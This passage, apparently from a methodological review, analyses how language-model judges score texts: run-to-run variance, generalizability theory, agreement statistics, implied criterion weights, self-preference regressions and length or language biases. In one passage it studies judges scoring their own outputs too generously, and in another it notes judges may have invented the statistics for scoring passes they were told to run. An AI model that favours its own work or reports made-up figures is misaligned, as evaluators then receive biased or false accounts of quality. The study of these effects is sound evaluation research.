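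The evidence on scoring each dimension in a separate call seems contradictory. When Sunkavalli had six cheap judges score 125 Brazilian essays this way, their median residual halo (the correlation between dimensions in the Rasch model's residuals) fell from .31 to .16, and it fell for five of the six judges. In Li and Chaturvedi's data, separate calls had a smaller CorrGap than a single call in 8 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Qwen3 improved on all four datasets, but Gemma 3 was slightly worse on average.

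Both results can be right, because the two statistics are affected by different things. Within a single call, the judge may happen to give a high first score and then keep scoring high. This raises all the scores for that essay together, so it counts as residual halo. But if the first score was high by chance, it is unrelated to the essay's other qualities and doesn't affect CorrGap. Scoring each dimension in a separate call removes this effect. It doesn't change how the judge reacts to the text itself, so if bad grammar lowers the score for argument, it will do so in separate calls too, and this contributes to both statistics.

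On this account, the median of .31 would consist of about .16 from reactions that persist across calls and .15 from influences within one call. The .15 is plausible, because variation between runs made up about a third of a judge's departures on particular essays in the main essay data (7.8% of the total variance, compared with 14.3% for the stable part). An accurate first score could also affect later ones, which would increase CorrGap in a single call. Qwen3's higher gap may reflect this effect, but Llama and Gemma show little sign of it.

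The setups also differ in whether the judges wrote anything between scores. Sunkavalli's judges had a limit of 100 tokens and returned only numbers, so each score directly followed the last. Li and Chaturvedi's judges wrote an analysis before each score, even in a single call, which might weaken the previous score's influence. The test on GPT-4.1 gives reason to doubt this, because asking for an analysis there strengthened that influence.

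The drop in residual halo doesn't prove that the separate scores are more accurate, because separate calls could lower the correlation simply by adding independent noise to each dimension. The residual correlation also depends on which raters were used to fit the model, and this test was exploratory. The Brazilian essays have human scores on all five dimensions, so a fairly direct check would be to compute CorrGap for them twice, once with the dimensions scored together and once with them scored separately.

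## Patterns that set one model's ratings apart from another's

Some of the patterns described so far appear in nearly every judge. In the essay audit, for example, all eleven models scored the English essays lower than trained people did. A bias is specific to one model only if other models don't show it when they score the same texts with the same rubric. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) treat differences between judges as a threat to validity, because the same answer can get a different score from a different judge.

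Shared and model-specific biases can occur in the same data. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* compared four models' ratings of simulated counselling sessions in Japanese with those of an expert panel. On two of the five outcomes, all four models gave higher scores than the panel, by 0.93 to 1.93 points. On the other three, the differences depended on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 was within 0.1 points of the panel on two of these three outcomes, while Claude Fable 5 was 0.12 and 0.37 points above the panel on the same two.

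In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026), three models reviewed 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more lenient than GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and the human reviewers. Its most common score was 8 for accepted papers and 6 for rejected ones, compared with 6 and 4 for the others. None of the models gave a 0 or a 10, and none scored papers chosen for a talk significantly higher than papers accepted as posters. The human reviewers did score the talk papers significantly higher, but this comparison favours them because the conference bases its decisions partly on their ratings.

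### How generalizability theory divides the variance

Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. It then predicts how reliable the scores would be with a different number of judges or runs. The essay audit suits this method well because all twelve judges scored every Brazilian essay three times.

The calculation starts from averages. Each essay has an average score over 12 judges and 36 runs. Among essays on the same topic, the variance of these averages is

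$$\sigma^2_{E}+\frac{\sigma^2_{JE}}{12}+\frac{\sigma^2_{R}}{36}$$

where $\sigma^2_E$ is the variance between essays, $\sigma^2_{JE}$ the judge-by-essay interaction and $\sigma^2_R$ the variance between repeated runs. The last two terms are there because twelve judges and 36 runs don't cancel every error. To get the essay component, one estimates these terms from the differences within each essay and subtracts them. Sunkavalli obtained the following components for total scores:

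| Source | Variance | Share | Standard deviation, points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Essay, within a topic | 13,716 | 56.7% | 117 |
| Judge severity | 4,048 | 16.7% | 64 |
| Judge by essay | 3,471 | 14.3% | 59 |
| Repeated runs | 1,877 | 7.8% | 43 |
| Topic | 836 | 3.5% | 29 |
| Judge by topic | 245 | 1.0% | 16 |

The judge-by-essay component is almost as large as severity. After subtracting a judge's average severity, its score for a given essay is still typically 59 points above or below the panel's, and this gap persists over repeated runs. If two randomly chosen judges each score the same essay once, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 139 points. Correcting both for severity reduces this only to about 106. Judges' severity hardly varies with the topic, so one correction per judge would be enough for all eight topics.

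If the variance between essays were half as large, the same judges' severity would account for 23% of the total variance instead of 16.7%. Sunkavalli expects essays to account for a larger share in an ordinary sample than in this one. A smaller share seems more likely if the sampling increased the proportion of very weak and very strong essays. The standard deviations in points are probably a better guide than these percentages to how the judges would behave elsewhere.

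### More runs or more judges?

The second part of the method, called a decision study, uses the components to predict reliability. With $J$ judges and $K$ runs each, the generalizability coefficient for essays on one topic is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_E}{\sigma^2_E+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{JE}}{J}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_R}{JK}}$$

It ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how well the scores would reproduce the differences between essays if other judges of the same kind took over. Severity is absent because it doesn't change the order of the essays when the same judges score all of them. A pass mark depends on the level of the scores too, so the coefficient for that use adds the severity and judge-by-topic components, divided by $J$, to the denominator. The audit's components give these values:

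| Design | Order of essays only | Order and level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One judge, one run | .72 | .59 |
| One judge, three runs | .77 | .62 |
| One judge, unlimited runs | .80 | .64 |
| Three judges, one run each | .88 | .81 |

Three judges that each score an essay once are more reliable than one judge that scores it any number of times, because more runs reduce only the last term in the denominator. Nine of the twelve judges passed the .80 consistency threshold with a single run because the coefficient in that test counted only variation between runs as error. The test therefore measured whether a judge's own scores agree across runs.

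The table doesn't show how accurate the scores are, because the essay component includes any error that all twelve judges share.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* applies the theory to studies that rank AI systems, where individual texts are only a means of measuring differences between systems. If one judge prefers system A's answers and another prefers system B's, having both systems answer thousands more questions would average out differences between questions, but the judges would still disagree about the systems. Only adding more judges reduces this error. It is also hard to estimate how much the systems truly differ, because a study may have thousands of answers but only a few systems.

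*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports that, in its applications, one or two factors accounted for most of the variance, most often the choice of judge model. Temperature and further repetitions mattered much less. The paper recommends first running a small pilot in which a broad range of models score the same items, and checking how the results change when one judge is left out.

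### Seven models and two people on a Chinese exam

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) used the method to compare models with human raters. Thirty American college students each wrote two stories and two emails in Chinese for tasks from the AP Chinese exam. Two trained people and seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave each text an overall score from 0 to 6. The table shows the variance components for differences between raters.

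| Source | People, stories | Models, stories | People, emails | Models, emails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severity across tasks | .091 | .036 | .096 | .000 |
| Severity that varies by task | .000 | .070 | .004 | .188 |
| Student by rater | .059 | .094 | .054 | .021 |
| Remaining variation | .068 | .311 | .088 | .396 |

Song and colleagues conclude that the models differed less in severity than the human raters did, but disagreed more about how to rank the students. With two raters scoring two tasks of each type, the generalizability coefficient would be .81 for human raters and .71 for models.

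The first conclusion holds only for severity averaged over tasks. A model could be strict on one email task and lenient on the other, so its average looked normal. Adding the first two rows gives the differences in severity on a single task. On stories, these are .106 for the models and .091 for the people. On emails, they are .188 for the models and .100 for the people. The scores for separate dimensions don't support the conclusion very well either. For task completion in the stories, the severity component was .169 for the models and zero for the people.

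The greater disagreement about students is also hard to interpret, because most of it is in the last row, which combines a rater's reaction to a particular text with random variation between runs. The audit had repeated runs, so it could separate the two. With only two people, each human severity component is also based on a single difference, so the exact values deserve little weight.

These models still appear closer to one another in average severity than those in the essay audit. One possible reason is that Song and colleagues gave them sample texts scored at several levels, while the audit's judges had only a rubric. Neither study tested this by adding or removing samples.

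The study also estimated that scores from one person and two models were more reliable than scores from three models. For emails, however, adding a second model to a panel of one person and one model lowered reliability, because the person's score then counted for one third of the average instead of half.

### Krippendorff's alpha and severity

*Evaluative Fingerprints* (Nasser, 2026) reports very little agreement between models. Nine models each rated 120 video-based items three times, for a total of 3,240 evaluations. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between the judges, was .042. On two dimensions it was below zero, which Nasser describes as more disagreement than random noise would predict.

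Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement between judges on the same text with the disagreement expected by chance:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For scores on an interval scale, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between two judges' scores for the same text. $D_e$ is the average squared difference between any two scores in the data, whichever text they belong to. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that scores for the same text are no closer than scores drawn at random.

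Suppose one judge gives three texts the scores 1, 2 and 3, and another gives them 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is 1. The judges differ by 2 points on every text, so $D_o$ is 4. The six scores form 15 pairs, whose squared differences add up to 60, so $D_e$ is also 4 and alpha is 0. If the second judge gives 4, 5 and 6 instead, alpha falls to −.29. Both judges still put the texts in the same order, so alpha can be negative even when judges agree on which texts are better.

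Subtracting each judge's own average from its scores, called centring, turns both lists into −1, 0 and 1, so alpha becomes 1. Comparing alpha before and after centring shows how much of the disagreement comes from severity. With the variance components of the essay audit, alpha would be about .6 before centring and .7 after.

Differences in severity alone could explain an alpha of .042. With nine judges and 120 items, the standard deviation of the judges' averages would have to be about two and a half times that of the items' quality. In the essay audit, severity varied only about half as much as quality. But the ratio could be much higher if the items were similar in quality, and on a dimension where all the items were equally good, differences in severity alone would give an alpha of −.12.

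If alpha stayed close to zero after centring, one would have to check whether each judge's centred scores repeat from run to run. If they do, the judges have stable but different opinions about the items; otherwise, most of the remaining differences are noise.

### Recognising a judge by its scores

Nasser also trained a classifier to identify which judge had produced an evaluation. It was right 77.1% of the time using only the rubric scores, compared with 11% for guessing among the nine judges. Accuracy rose to 89.9% when it also received features such as how a judge uses evidence. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 could be told apart with 99.6% accuracy, but this figure isn't comparable to the others because guessing between two models is right half the time.

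A classifier can tell two judges apart just because one gives higher scores on average, so its success doesn't by itself show that each judge has a "distinct, stable theory of quality", as Nasser concludes. If two judges' scores have the same spread but their averages on one dimension are one standard deviation apart, the best possible classifier can identify the judge from one score 69% of the time. With five such dimensions, whose scores are otherwise unrelated, accuracy rises to 87%. It reaches 99.6% if the gap on each of the five is 2.4 standard deviations.

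Separating nine judges is harder. If they differed only in overall severity, at evenly spaced levels, neighbouring judges would have to be about 2.3 standard deviations apart to reach 77.1%, and a short scale has hardly any room for that. But judges can be harsh on one dimension and lenient on another, as the models in the hate-speech study were, and nine profiles of this kind can be distinct with much smaller gaps.

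Differences in how judges use the scale also help identify which one gave a score. If two judges have the same average but one's scores are spread three times as widely, a classifier can identify the judge from a single score with 74% accuracy by assigning scores near that average to the judge with the narrower spread. A preference for particular scores, such as 90 and 95, is another clue.

Small differences also become easier to detect over many scores. *Who's Your Judge?* (2025) tried to distinguish model-made from human-made ratings. On one dataset, the F1 score, a measure of detection accuracy out of 100%, rose from 63.9% with a single rating to 85.0% with groups of 16. Detection was much harder when texts were rated on fewer dimensions, with F1 dropping from 97.2% to 72.3% in one test. A difference in severity of only half a standard deviation would produce a similar rise with group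 size, from 60% accuracy with one score to 84% with 16.

A classifier that receives only the rubric scores from one evaluation has no information about which item was scored, so it can't detect that one judge rates a particular video higher than the others do. It can use the level and spread of the scores and how they combine across dimensions. Its success is therefore weak evidence that judges disagree about what makes a good text, and the judge-by-text interaction would be better evidence.

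Retraining the classifier on centred scores can mislead when all the original scores are whole numbers. If a judge's average is 3.4, its positive centred scores all end in .6 and its negative ones in .4, so a flexible classifier can recognise the judge from the decimals. A safer test is to shuffle each judge's scores among the items, separately for each dimension, before training and testing the classifier. Shuffling keeps the judge's severity and scale use on every dimension but breaks the links between dimensions. If accuracy stays near 77%, severity and scale use are enough to explain it. All three runs of an item should also go together in either the training data or the test data, since near-identical copies in both would inflate accuracy.

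Averaging the ratings of the two judges in the example above gives 2, 3 and 4, which keeps the order both gave. Nasser argues that averaging a panel of judges produces a verdict that corresponds to no judge's actual values, but this objection applies only where the judges disagree about the texts themselves.

### Which dimensions count towards the overall score?

Judges may also differ in how much each dimension contributes to their overall score. One can estimate this with a regression, which finds the weighted sum of the dimension scores that comes closest to the overall score:

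$$o_i=\beta_0+\sum_d\beta_d f_{id}+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $o_i$ is the overall score for text $i$, $f_{id}$ is its score on dimension $d$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the residual. The coefficients $\beta_d$ are the judge's implied weights, and $R^2$ is the share of the variance in overall scores that the weighted sum explains.

*Autorubric* (2026) used this method on exam answers that people had graded by marking each criterion as met or not met. On three of four questions, $R^2$ was at least .985, and the weights were close to the one or two points that the grading scheme awards for each criterion. When graders add up separate points, the regression recovers their rule almost perfectly.

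The method works much worse when dimensions are strongly correlated. Suppose a judge's coherence and relevance scores correlate at .95, and all scores have a standard deviation of 1. In one sample of texts, the overall score correlates at .80 with coherence and .78 with relevance, and in another sample the two values are reversed.

| Sample | Weight of coherence | Weight of relevance | $R^2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
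| 1 | .61 | .21 | .64 |
| 2 | .21 | .61 | .64 |

Coherence seems three times as important as relevance in one sample and a third as important in the other, although the correlations changed by only .02. Equal weights would predict the overall score almost as well. The estimated weights depend on the few texts where the two scores differ, because only these show which dimension matters more.

If two dimensions correlate at $r$, the standard error of each weight is $1/\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. In Stureborg and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's coherence and consistency scores correlated at .979, which makes this factor about 5, so an equally precise estimate would need 24 times as many texts. The implied weights are therefore least certain for judges with a strong halo effect.

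Different weights also don't necessarily mean different priorities, because judges may disagree about how good a text is on a given dimension. *JudgeProfile* (2026) fitted the verdicts of 19 judges to 87 attributes of the answers, once with each judge's own reading of the attributes and once with the majority's. It scaled the coefficients so that their average size over all attributes is 1.

| Attribute | Judge's own reading | Majority reading |
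| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct final answer | 4.29 | 3.26 |
| Quality of strategy | 3.20 | 3.88 |
| Calibration | 1.92 | 3.26 |
| Harmfulness | −5.71 | −2.54 |

A correct final answer counts for more than good strategy with the judges' own readings, but for less with the majority's. The penalty for harmfulness is more than twice as large with a judge's own reading, perhaps because judges penalise what they themselves consider harmful, even when the majority disagrees. *JudgeProfile* warns that correlations among the attributes affect the coefficients.

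A developer can avoid estimating weights by setting them in advance. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) has a model compare pairs of criteria by their importance to the user's request and turn the results into weights. These weights determine how to combine the criterion scores, but they don't show how a judge reaches an overall score on its own.

### When the criteria don't explain the verdict

Feuer and colleagues applied the regression to the four judges that compared answers to the Arena-Hard Auto questions. In each reply, a judge compared two answers on five criteria, such as correctness and style, then gave an overall verdict on a five-step scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Adding squares and products of the criterion scores to the regression explained only 2 to 4 percentage points more of the variance in verdicts. The table shows the share of the variance that remained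 unexplained.

| Judge | Unexplained variance |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60% to 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87% to 90% |

Feuer and colleagues give an average of about 55%, which matches the average for the four judges in one of the two settings. The settings differ in the AI systems compared. The average across all eight combinations of judge, setting and reasoning mode is 61.5%. They interpret the high figures as a failure to follow the rubric.

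A regression on a judge's criterion scores can leave much of the variance in its verdicts unexplained even if the judge follows its instructions perfectly. The judges' instructions were to consider how important each criterion was for the particular task before giving a verdict. Suppose a judge bases its verdicts only on correctness for half of the questions and only on style for the other half. If the two scores are unrelated and vary equally, a regression with one set of weights gives each score a weight of one half and explains only 50% of the variance, although the scores fully determine every verdict.

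When two criteria correlate at $r$, the unexplained share in this example is $(1-r)/2$. At .93, which Feuer and colleagues report for most pairs of criteria, it would be 3.5%. Changing weights could therefore account for a large unexplained share only if the scores correlate much less in individual comparisons. Fitting separate weights for groups of similar questions could test this explanation. Feuer and colleagues define a measure of this kind, but the 55% comes from regressions with one set of weights.

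Missing data could account for another part of the unexplained variance. When the software couldn't extract a score from a reply, it recorded a tie. This happened in about 13% to 17% of cases for DeepSeek-R1-32B in the settings in the table, compared with 0.06% for GPT-4o mini. If a tie replaced only the criterion scores or only the verdict, it would break the connection between them. Even then, if the judge were otherwise perfect, these cases would leave only about 13% to 17% of the variance unexplained, far less than 87%.

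Rounding to the five-step scale also leaves some variance unexplained, about 8% if a judge's weighted sum has a standard deviation of one step. A weighted sum would also fit poorly if the judge followed a rule that depends on the worst criterion, such as rejecting any unsafe answer. But the squares and products should capture part of such a rule, and they added little here.

The unexplained share can also be large because the verdicts hardly vary. If the residuals have a standard deviation of half a step, they make up 25% of the variance when the verdicts have a standard deviation of one step, but 69% when the verdicts' standard deviation is 0.6 steps, as might happen if one answer is nearly always better. Comparing judges therefore requires knowing the size of the residuals as well as the unexplained percentage.

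Human grading can produce similar figures. On the remaining question in *Autorubric*, $R^2$ was only .542. Of the 15 students whose answers the graders marked as correct overall, 13 received full marks without credit for any individual criterion. The graders evidently judged these answers as a whole. *Autorubric* also attributes the low $R^2$ to manual adjustments to 17% of the scores, but this explanation is less convincing because the regression first subtracted the recorded adjustments.

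A small unexplained share doesn't prove that a judge is good, either, because a halo effect or averaging can also produce one. Arena-Hard Auto converts the verdicts into a ranking of systems with a method similar to Elo ratings in chess, and the criteria then explain 99.8% of the variance. Feuer and colleagues argue that the conversion hides uncertainty. But each system's rating combines verdicts on 500 questions, so much of the random error cancels, and five criteria can closely fit a small number of systems even by chance.

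Repeating every comparison would show which residuals are noise, because those would change from run to run. A residual that recurs means the judge's verdict consistently depends on something the regression omits, such as different weights for that question or a quality outside the rubric.

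## Preferences for text features and for a model's own writing

A judge has a feature bias if its score changes with some property of a text, such as length, tone, language or author, while the quality it should be rating stays the same. A judge that gives longer answers higher scores doesn't necessarily have this bias, because the longer answers may be better.

Researchers hold quality fixed in two ways. They can adjust for it statistically by comparing texts with the same reference score, which assumes that the score captures every relevant difference in quality. They can also edit a text to change only the feature being studied, which assumes that the edit doesn't affect quality. No edit can change who wrote a text, so studies of self-preference mostly rely on adjustment.

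### A regression for self-preference

If a judge scores its own texts higher than other models' texts, its own may simply be better. If it scores its own texts higher than people do, it may be lenient towards everyone. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, combine the two comparisons in a regression. With a term for one text feature, it is

$$X_{tdj}=\alpha+\delta_j+\beta_jY_{td}+\gamma_j\,\text{Own}_{tj}+\lambda_{F(j)}\,\text{Family}_{tj}+\phi_jL_t+\eta_d+e_{tdj}$$

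- $X_{tdj}$ is judge $j$'s score for text $t$ on dimension $d$, and $Y_{td}$ is the reference score. The slope $\beta_j$ measures how strongly the judge's scores follow the reference.
- $\delta_j$ is the judge's general leniency, and $\eta_d$ is a shift for each dimension.
- Own is 1 if the judge wrote the text and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma_j$ is the judge's self-preference in points.
- Family is 1 if a different model from the judge's family $F(j)$ wrote the text, such as one Claude model judging another. Its coefficient $\lambda_{F(j)}$ is the family preference.
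- $L_t$ is the feature, for example length, and $\phi_j$ is its effect on the judge's scores.
- $\alpha$ is a constant and $e_{tdj}$ the residual.

If two texts both have a reference score of 0.5, a judge with $\beta=0.8$, $\gamma=0.25$ and all other terms equal to zero gives another model's text 0.40 and its own 0.65. If the judge's own texts are better, they have higher reference scores, which the term $\beta_jY_{td}$ accounts for. General leniency raises all the judge's scores equally, so it is included in $\delta_j$.

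Both preferences are relative to texts from other families, because Family is 0 for the judge's own texts. A judge that favors the style of its whole family equally would have $\gamma=\lambda$, so $\gamma-\lambda$ measures any extra preference for its own writing.

### Estimates for nine models

Spiliopoulou and colleagues had nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, respond to 596 prompts that asked for answers or summaries. The models then scored all 5,364 texts on six dimensions. Three trained annotators scored them too, and the average of the annotators' scores served as the reference.

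GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all scored their own texts higher than the reference justified. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own texts too low, especially on faithfulness. The Claude and GPT judges also favoured other models from their own families, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not.

These effects are small. The self-preference of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is comparable to a difference of 0.02 points, but that can change a ranking because average scores mostly lay between 0.90 and 1.0. The paper uses 90% confidence intervals, so among nine judges with no self-preference, about one would appear to have some by chance.

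A judge may also favour its own texts because they contain a feature that it rewards more than people do. A judge that rewards bullet lists and writes many of them would have a positive $\gamma$, even if it rewarded other models' lists just as much. Including the feature in the regression can separate this effect from a preference for the judge's own texts as such. Spiliopoulou and colleagues included length, and their estimates hardly changed, though they acknowledge that other aspects of style could still matter.

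### How noise in the reference can look like self-preference

Errors in human scores can make a perfect judge appear to prefer its own writing. Suppose a judge scores every text at its true quality. Its own texts average 8 out of 10, and those of other models average 6. Human scores are the true quality plus random error, and within each group, true quality accounts for 60% of the variance in human scores.

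The regression compares texts with the same human score. Because of regression to the mean, the average true quality of texts that people scored 7 lies between 7 and the average of their group. For the judge's own texts, which average 8, it is 8 − 0.6 × 1 = 7.4, and for other models' texts, which average 6, it is 6 + 0.6 × 1 = 6.6. The judge correctly scores its own texts 0.8 points higher, but this difference appears in the regression as self-preference.

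If $r$ is the reliability of the reference within each group and $\Delta$ is the true advantage of the judge's own texts, the estimate is

$$\hat\gamma=\gamma+(1-r)\Delta$$

| Judge's own texts are | Apparent self-preference, $r=.9$ | Apparent self-preference, $r=.6$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 points better | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| Equally good | 0 | 0 |
| 2 points worse | −0.2 | −0.8 |

Noise therefore makes strong models appear to favour themselves and weak models appear self-critical, which is roughly what *Play Favorites* found. Its annotators had an average Krippendorff's alpha of .28. If we treat this as the reliability of a single annotator, the average of three has a reliability of about .54. A true advantage of 0.04 points could then create an apparent self-preference of 0.02. All three annotators gave the same score in 81% of cases, but this does little to reduce the problem, because most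 texts got top scores and the regression depends on differences between scores.

Noise doesn't explain everything. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favoured texts by Claude v2, a weaker model, although noise should have produced the opposite effect. The human raters saw little difference in faithfulness between the models, so a quality gap probably doesn't explain the low scores Llama 3 8B gave its own texts.

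Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that variability in the human ratings can inflate the estimates. To test for this, they replaced the human scores with scores from judges in an unrelated model family and got similar results. But those scores also contain errors, which would bias the estimate in the same direction. It would be better to keep each annotator's scores separate and, in the regression, replace one annotator's score with a prediction based on another's score and the authorship terms. In the example above, this brings the estimate to zero if the annotators' errors are independent.

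Another option is to treat the human scores as outcomes, as well as the judge's. *Skewed Score*, from the UK AI Security Institute, models scores or pairwise choices as a function of features of the grader, such as whether it is a human or a model, and of the text, such as its length or which model wrote it. The framework uses generalised linear models, which suit rating scales better than an ordinary regression because they can predict the probability of each score or choice. It is also Bayesian, so it starts with a prior range of plausible values for each effect and uses the data to update that range. The same analysis can compare the models that wrote the texts, and the comparison then accounts for uncertainty about the graders.

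In such a model, self-preference is an interaction between grader and author. In the example, the judge's average scores for the two groups differ by 2 points, as do the human averages, so self-preference comes out as zero despite the noise. However, this comparison assumes that the judge spreads its scores as widely as people do. If the judge compressed all differences by half, its gap would be 1 point, and it would seem to undervalue its own texts. The slope $\beta_j$ in the regression is meant to correct for this, but noise in the reference distorts the slope.

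### Comparing a judge with its peers

When there are no human scores, one can compare a judge with the other judges. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, calculate the deviation of judge $i$ on text $j$ as

$$B_{ij}=X_{ij}-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq i}X_{kj}$$

The measure is the judge's score minus the average of the other $n-1$ judges' scores. It is called self-evaluation bias when the judge wrote the text.

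Five models each wrote a set of explanations of the risks that different kinds of merchants pose to a payment network. Each model then scored all five sets out of 10, once with the authors' names and once without. 26 payments industry experts also scored the sets without knowing which model had written each one. The last column of the table comes from their scores.

| Model | Own score minus other judges' | The same, names hidden | Own score minus experts' |
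| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.77 | +0.56 | +1.14 |
| Grok 4 | +0.71 | +0.60 | +1.03 |
| Perplexity Sonar | +0.21 | +0.15 | +0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.31 | −0.16 | +0.20 |
| GPT-5.1 | −0.33 | −0.30 | −0.01 |

GPT-5.1 gave its own work almost the same score as the experts did. It seems to undervalue that work only because the other four judges scored it 0.32 points higher than the experts. Across all judges and texts, the models' scores averaged 0.46 points above the experts'. The consensus measure can't detect this shared leniency, because the deviations for each text always add up to zero. For example, if all five judges overrate a text by one point, every deviation is zero.

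The measure also mixes self-preference with general severity. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored GPT-5.1's work 0.33 points lower than the other judges did, and it scored its own work lower by about the same amount. Leaving a judge out of its own comparison group doesn't remove severity, although Wang and colleagues argue that it separates bias from differences in how judges use the scale. With five judges, it only multiplies the judge's distance from the full panel's average by 5/4. Removing severity would require subtracting the judge's average deviation on other models' texts. Even then, a judge's reaction to a particular set would look the same as a preference for its author, because each model wrote only one set.

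Hiding the names reduced the models' deviations on their own work by 9% to 48%, and no deviation changed sign. Names therefore seem to explain only a minor part of the pattern. The exact figures are uncertain because the prompt told each judge to carry out ten scoring passes itself and report the mean and standard deviation, and the judges may have made up these numbers. In one printed example, GPT-5.1's five criterion scores average 9.22, but its reported total is 9.02.

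### Invariance and sensitivity to edits

With controlled edits, someone has to decide whether each edit should change the verdict. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (August 2026) measures a judge's response to both kinds of edits:

$$S=P(\text{same verdict after an irrelevant edit}),\qquad R=P(\text{different verdict after a relevant edit})$$

$S$ is the judge's invariance and $R$ its sensitivity.

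The seven judges assessed whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Relevant edits made a claim broader, for example by changing "this basin" to "all basins", or firmer, for example by removing "may". Irrelevant edits changed the formatting, formality or word order. Three people decided whether each edit made the claim stronger, without knowing which version was the original. The study kept 246 of 288 relevant edits and 96 of 190 irrelevant ones.

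The judges gave graded scores, which the researchers converted into verdicts using a cut-off. For each judge, they chose a cut-off that left at least 90% of verdicts unchanged after irrelevant edits. Invariance averaged .945, but sensitivity averaged only .319.

| Edit | Verdicts that changed |
| --- | --- |
| Extending the claim to another domain | 44.5% |
| Strengthening a quantifier | 44.5% |
| Removing a condition | 37.9% |
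| Adding an intensifier | 23.5% |
| Removing a hedge | 21.0% |
| Changing the word order | 8.4% |
| Changing the level of formality | 5.3% |
| Changing the format | 2.9% |

The judges respond to content, since relevant edits changed their verdicts about six times as often as irrelevant ones, but they missed about two thirds of the relevant edits. Sensitivity ranged from .093 for Llama 4 Scout to .561 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Part of this variation may come from the cut-offs, because a cut-off that makes a judge more sensitive generally makes it less invariant to irrelevant edits.

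These edits were also much subtler than the deliberate damage in the experiments described earlier, and typically changed a text's length by about 5%. A judge may detect such an edit but treat it as too small to affect its verdict. The .319 figure applies to overstated scientific claims and may be quite different for other qualities.

The .945 figure doesn't include length. The study was meant to include two kinds of edits that add words without adding content, but these were dropped because the annotators disagreed too often about whether the claim had changed. In a first batch of 46 padded sentences, most annotators thought the meaning had changed in 67.4% of the sentences. The model that wrote the padding had used phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something about the evidence. Filtering out such phrases reduced the share to 10.9%, but the annotators still disagreed about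 whether a more precise description changes the claim.

### Do judges overrate long texts?

Contreras (2026) collected 2,500 responses from 25 models for *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the responses for verbosity, but no judge rated responses from its own developer's models. People rated 300 of them. Averaged for each of the 25 models, the judges' verbosity ratings correlated with word count at .87, compared with .44 for the human ratings.

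Contreras presents this as an example of verbosity bias, but noise in the human ratings could explain most of the difference. The human averages have a reliability of only .31, so their expected correlation with any other measure is at most $\sqrt{.31}$, or about .56. Dividing the human correlation of .44 by .56 gives .79, which is fairly close to the judges' .87. The 95% interval for the human correlation is also wide, from .08 to .73.

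Verbosity ratings can also reasonably depend on length, so a bias would be clearer if length affected ratings of a different quality. The judges' ratings of responsiveness, meaning how well a response adapts to and engages with the user, correlated at no more than .16 with length, formatting or exclamation marks.

Older evidence from pairwise choices shows a stronger connection with length. *POLYRATING* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) estimated a rating for each model from its wins and losses, as in chess, and added terms for features of the answers. The table shows the average effect of each feature in rating points. For comparison, 50 points separated the best model from the tenth best on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on human votes.

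| Feature | Human judges | Model judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greater length | +41 | +48 |
| Favoured position | +3 | +38 |
| Greater readability | +11 | −4 |
| Greater formality | −15 | −4 |

The effect of length is similar for people and models. This analysis adjusts for the overall quality of the model that wrote an answer but not for the quality of the individual answer. If a model's longer answers tend to be better, some of the 41 and 48 points reflect quality rather than bias. The effect of position is easier to interpret because position doesn't affect an answer's quality.

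Human scores can't fully show how much of the length effect is bias, because people may overrate long texts too. In *Play Favorites*, the judges gave longer texts higher scores, but the association almost disappeared after adjusting for human scores, so the judges didn't favour length more than the annotators did. The regression wouldn't detect a length bias that the judges and annotators shared.

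*A Judge Should Know What Changed* reports that a simple program that saw only surface features, such as length and punctuation, reproduced 67.4% of the human choices in MT-Bench, a popular collection of compared answers, where guessing would get 50%. The paper does not establish whether people chose the longer answers because of their length. The designers of RewardBench, another collection, limited the length of the correct answers to keep judges from scoring well by preferring longer ones. As a result, a judge that always picks the shorter answer is right in 59.7% of pairs, which is better than chance.

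### Higher scores in some languages

Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, used professional translations to compare scores for the same questions and answers in 23 languages. They tested four prompted judges and four reward models, which are trained to output a number for the quality of an answer, usually to train other models.

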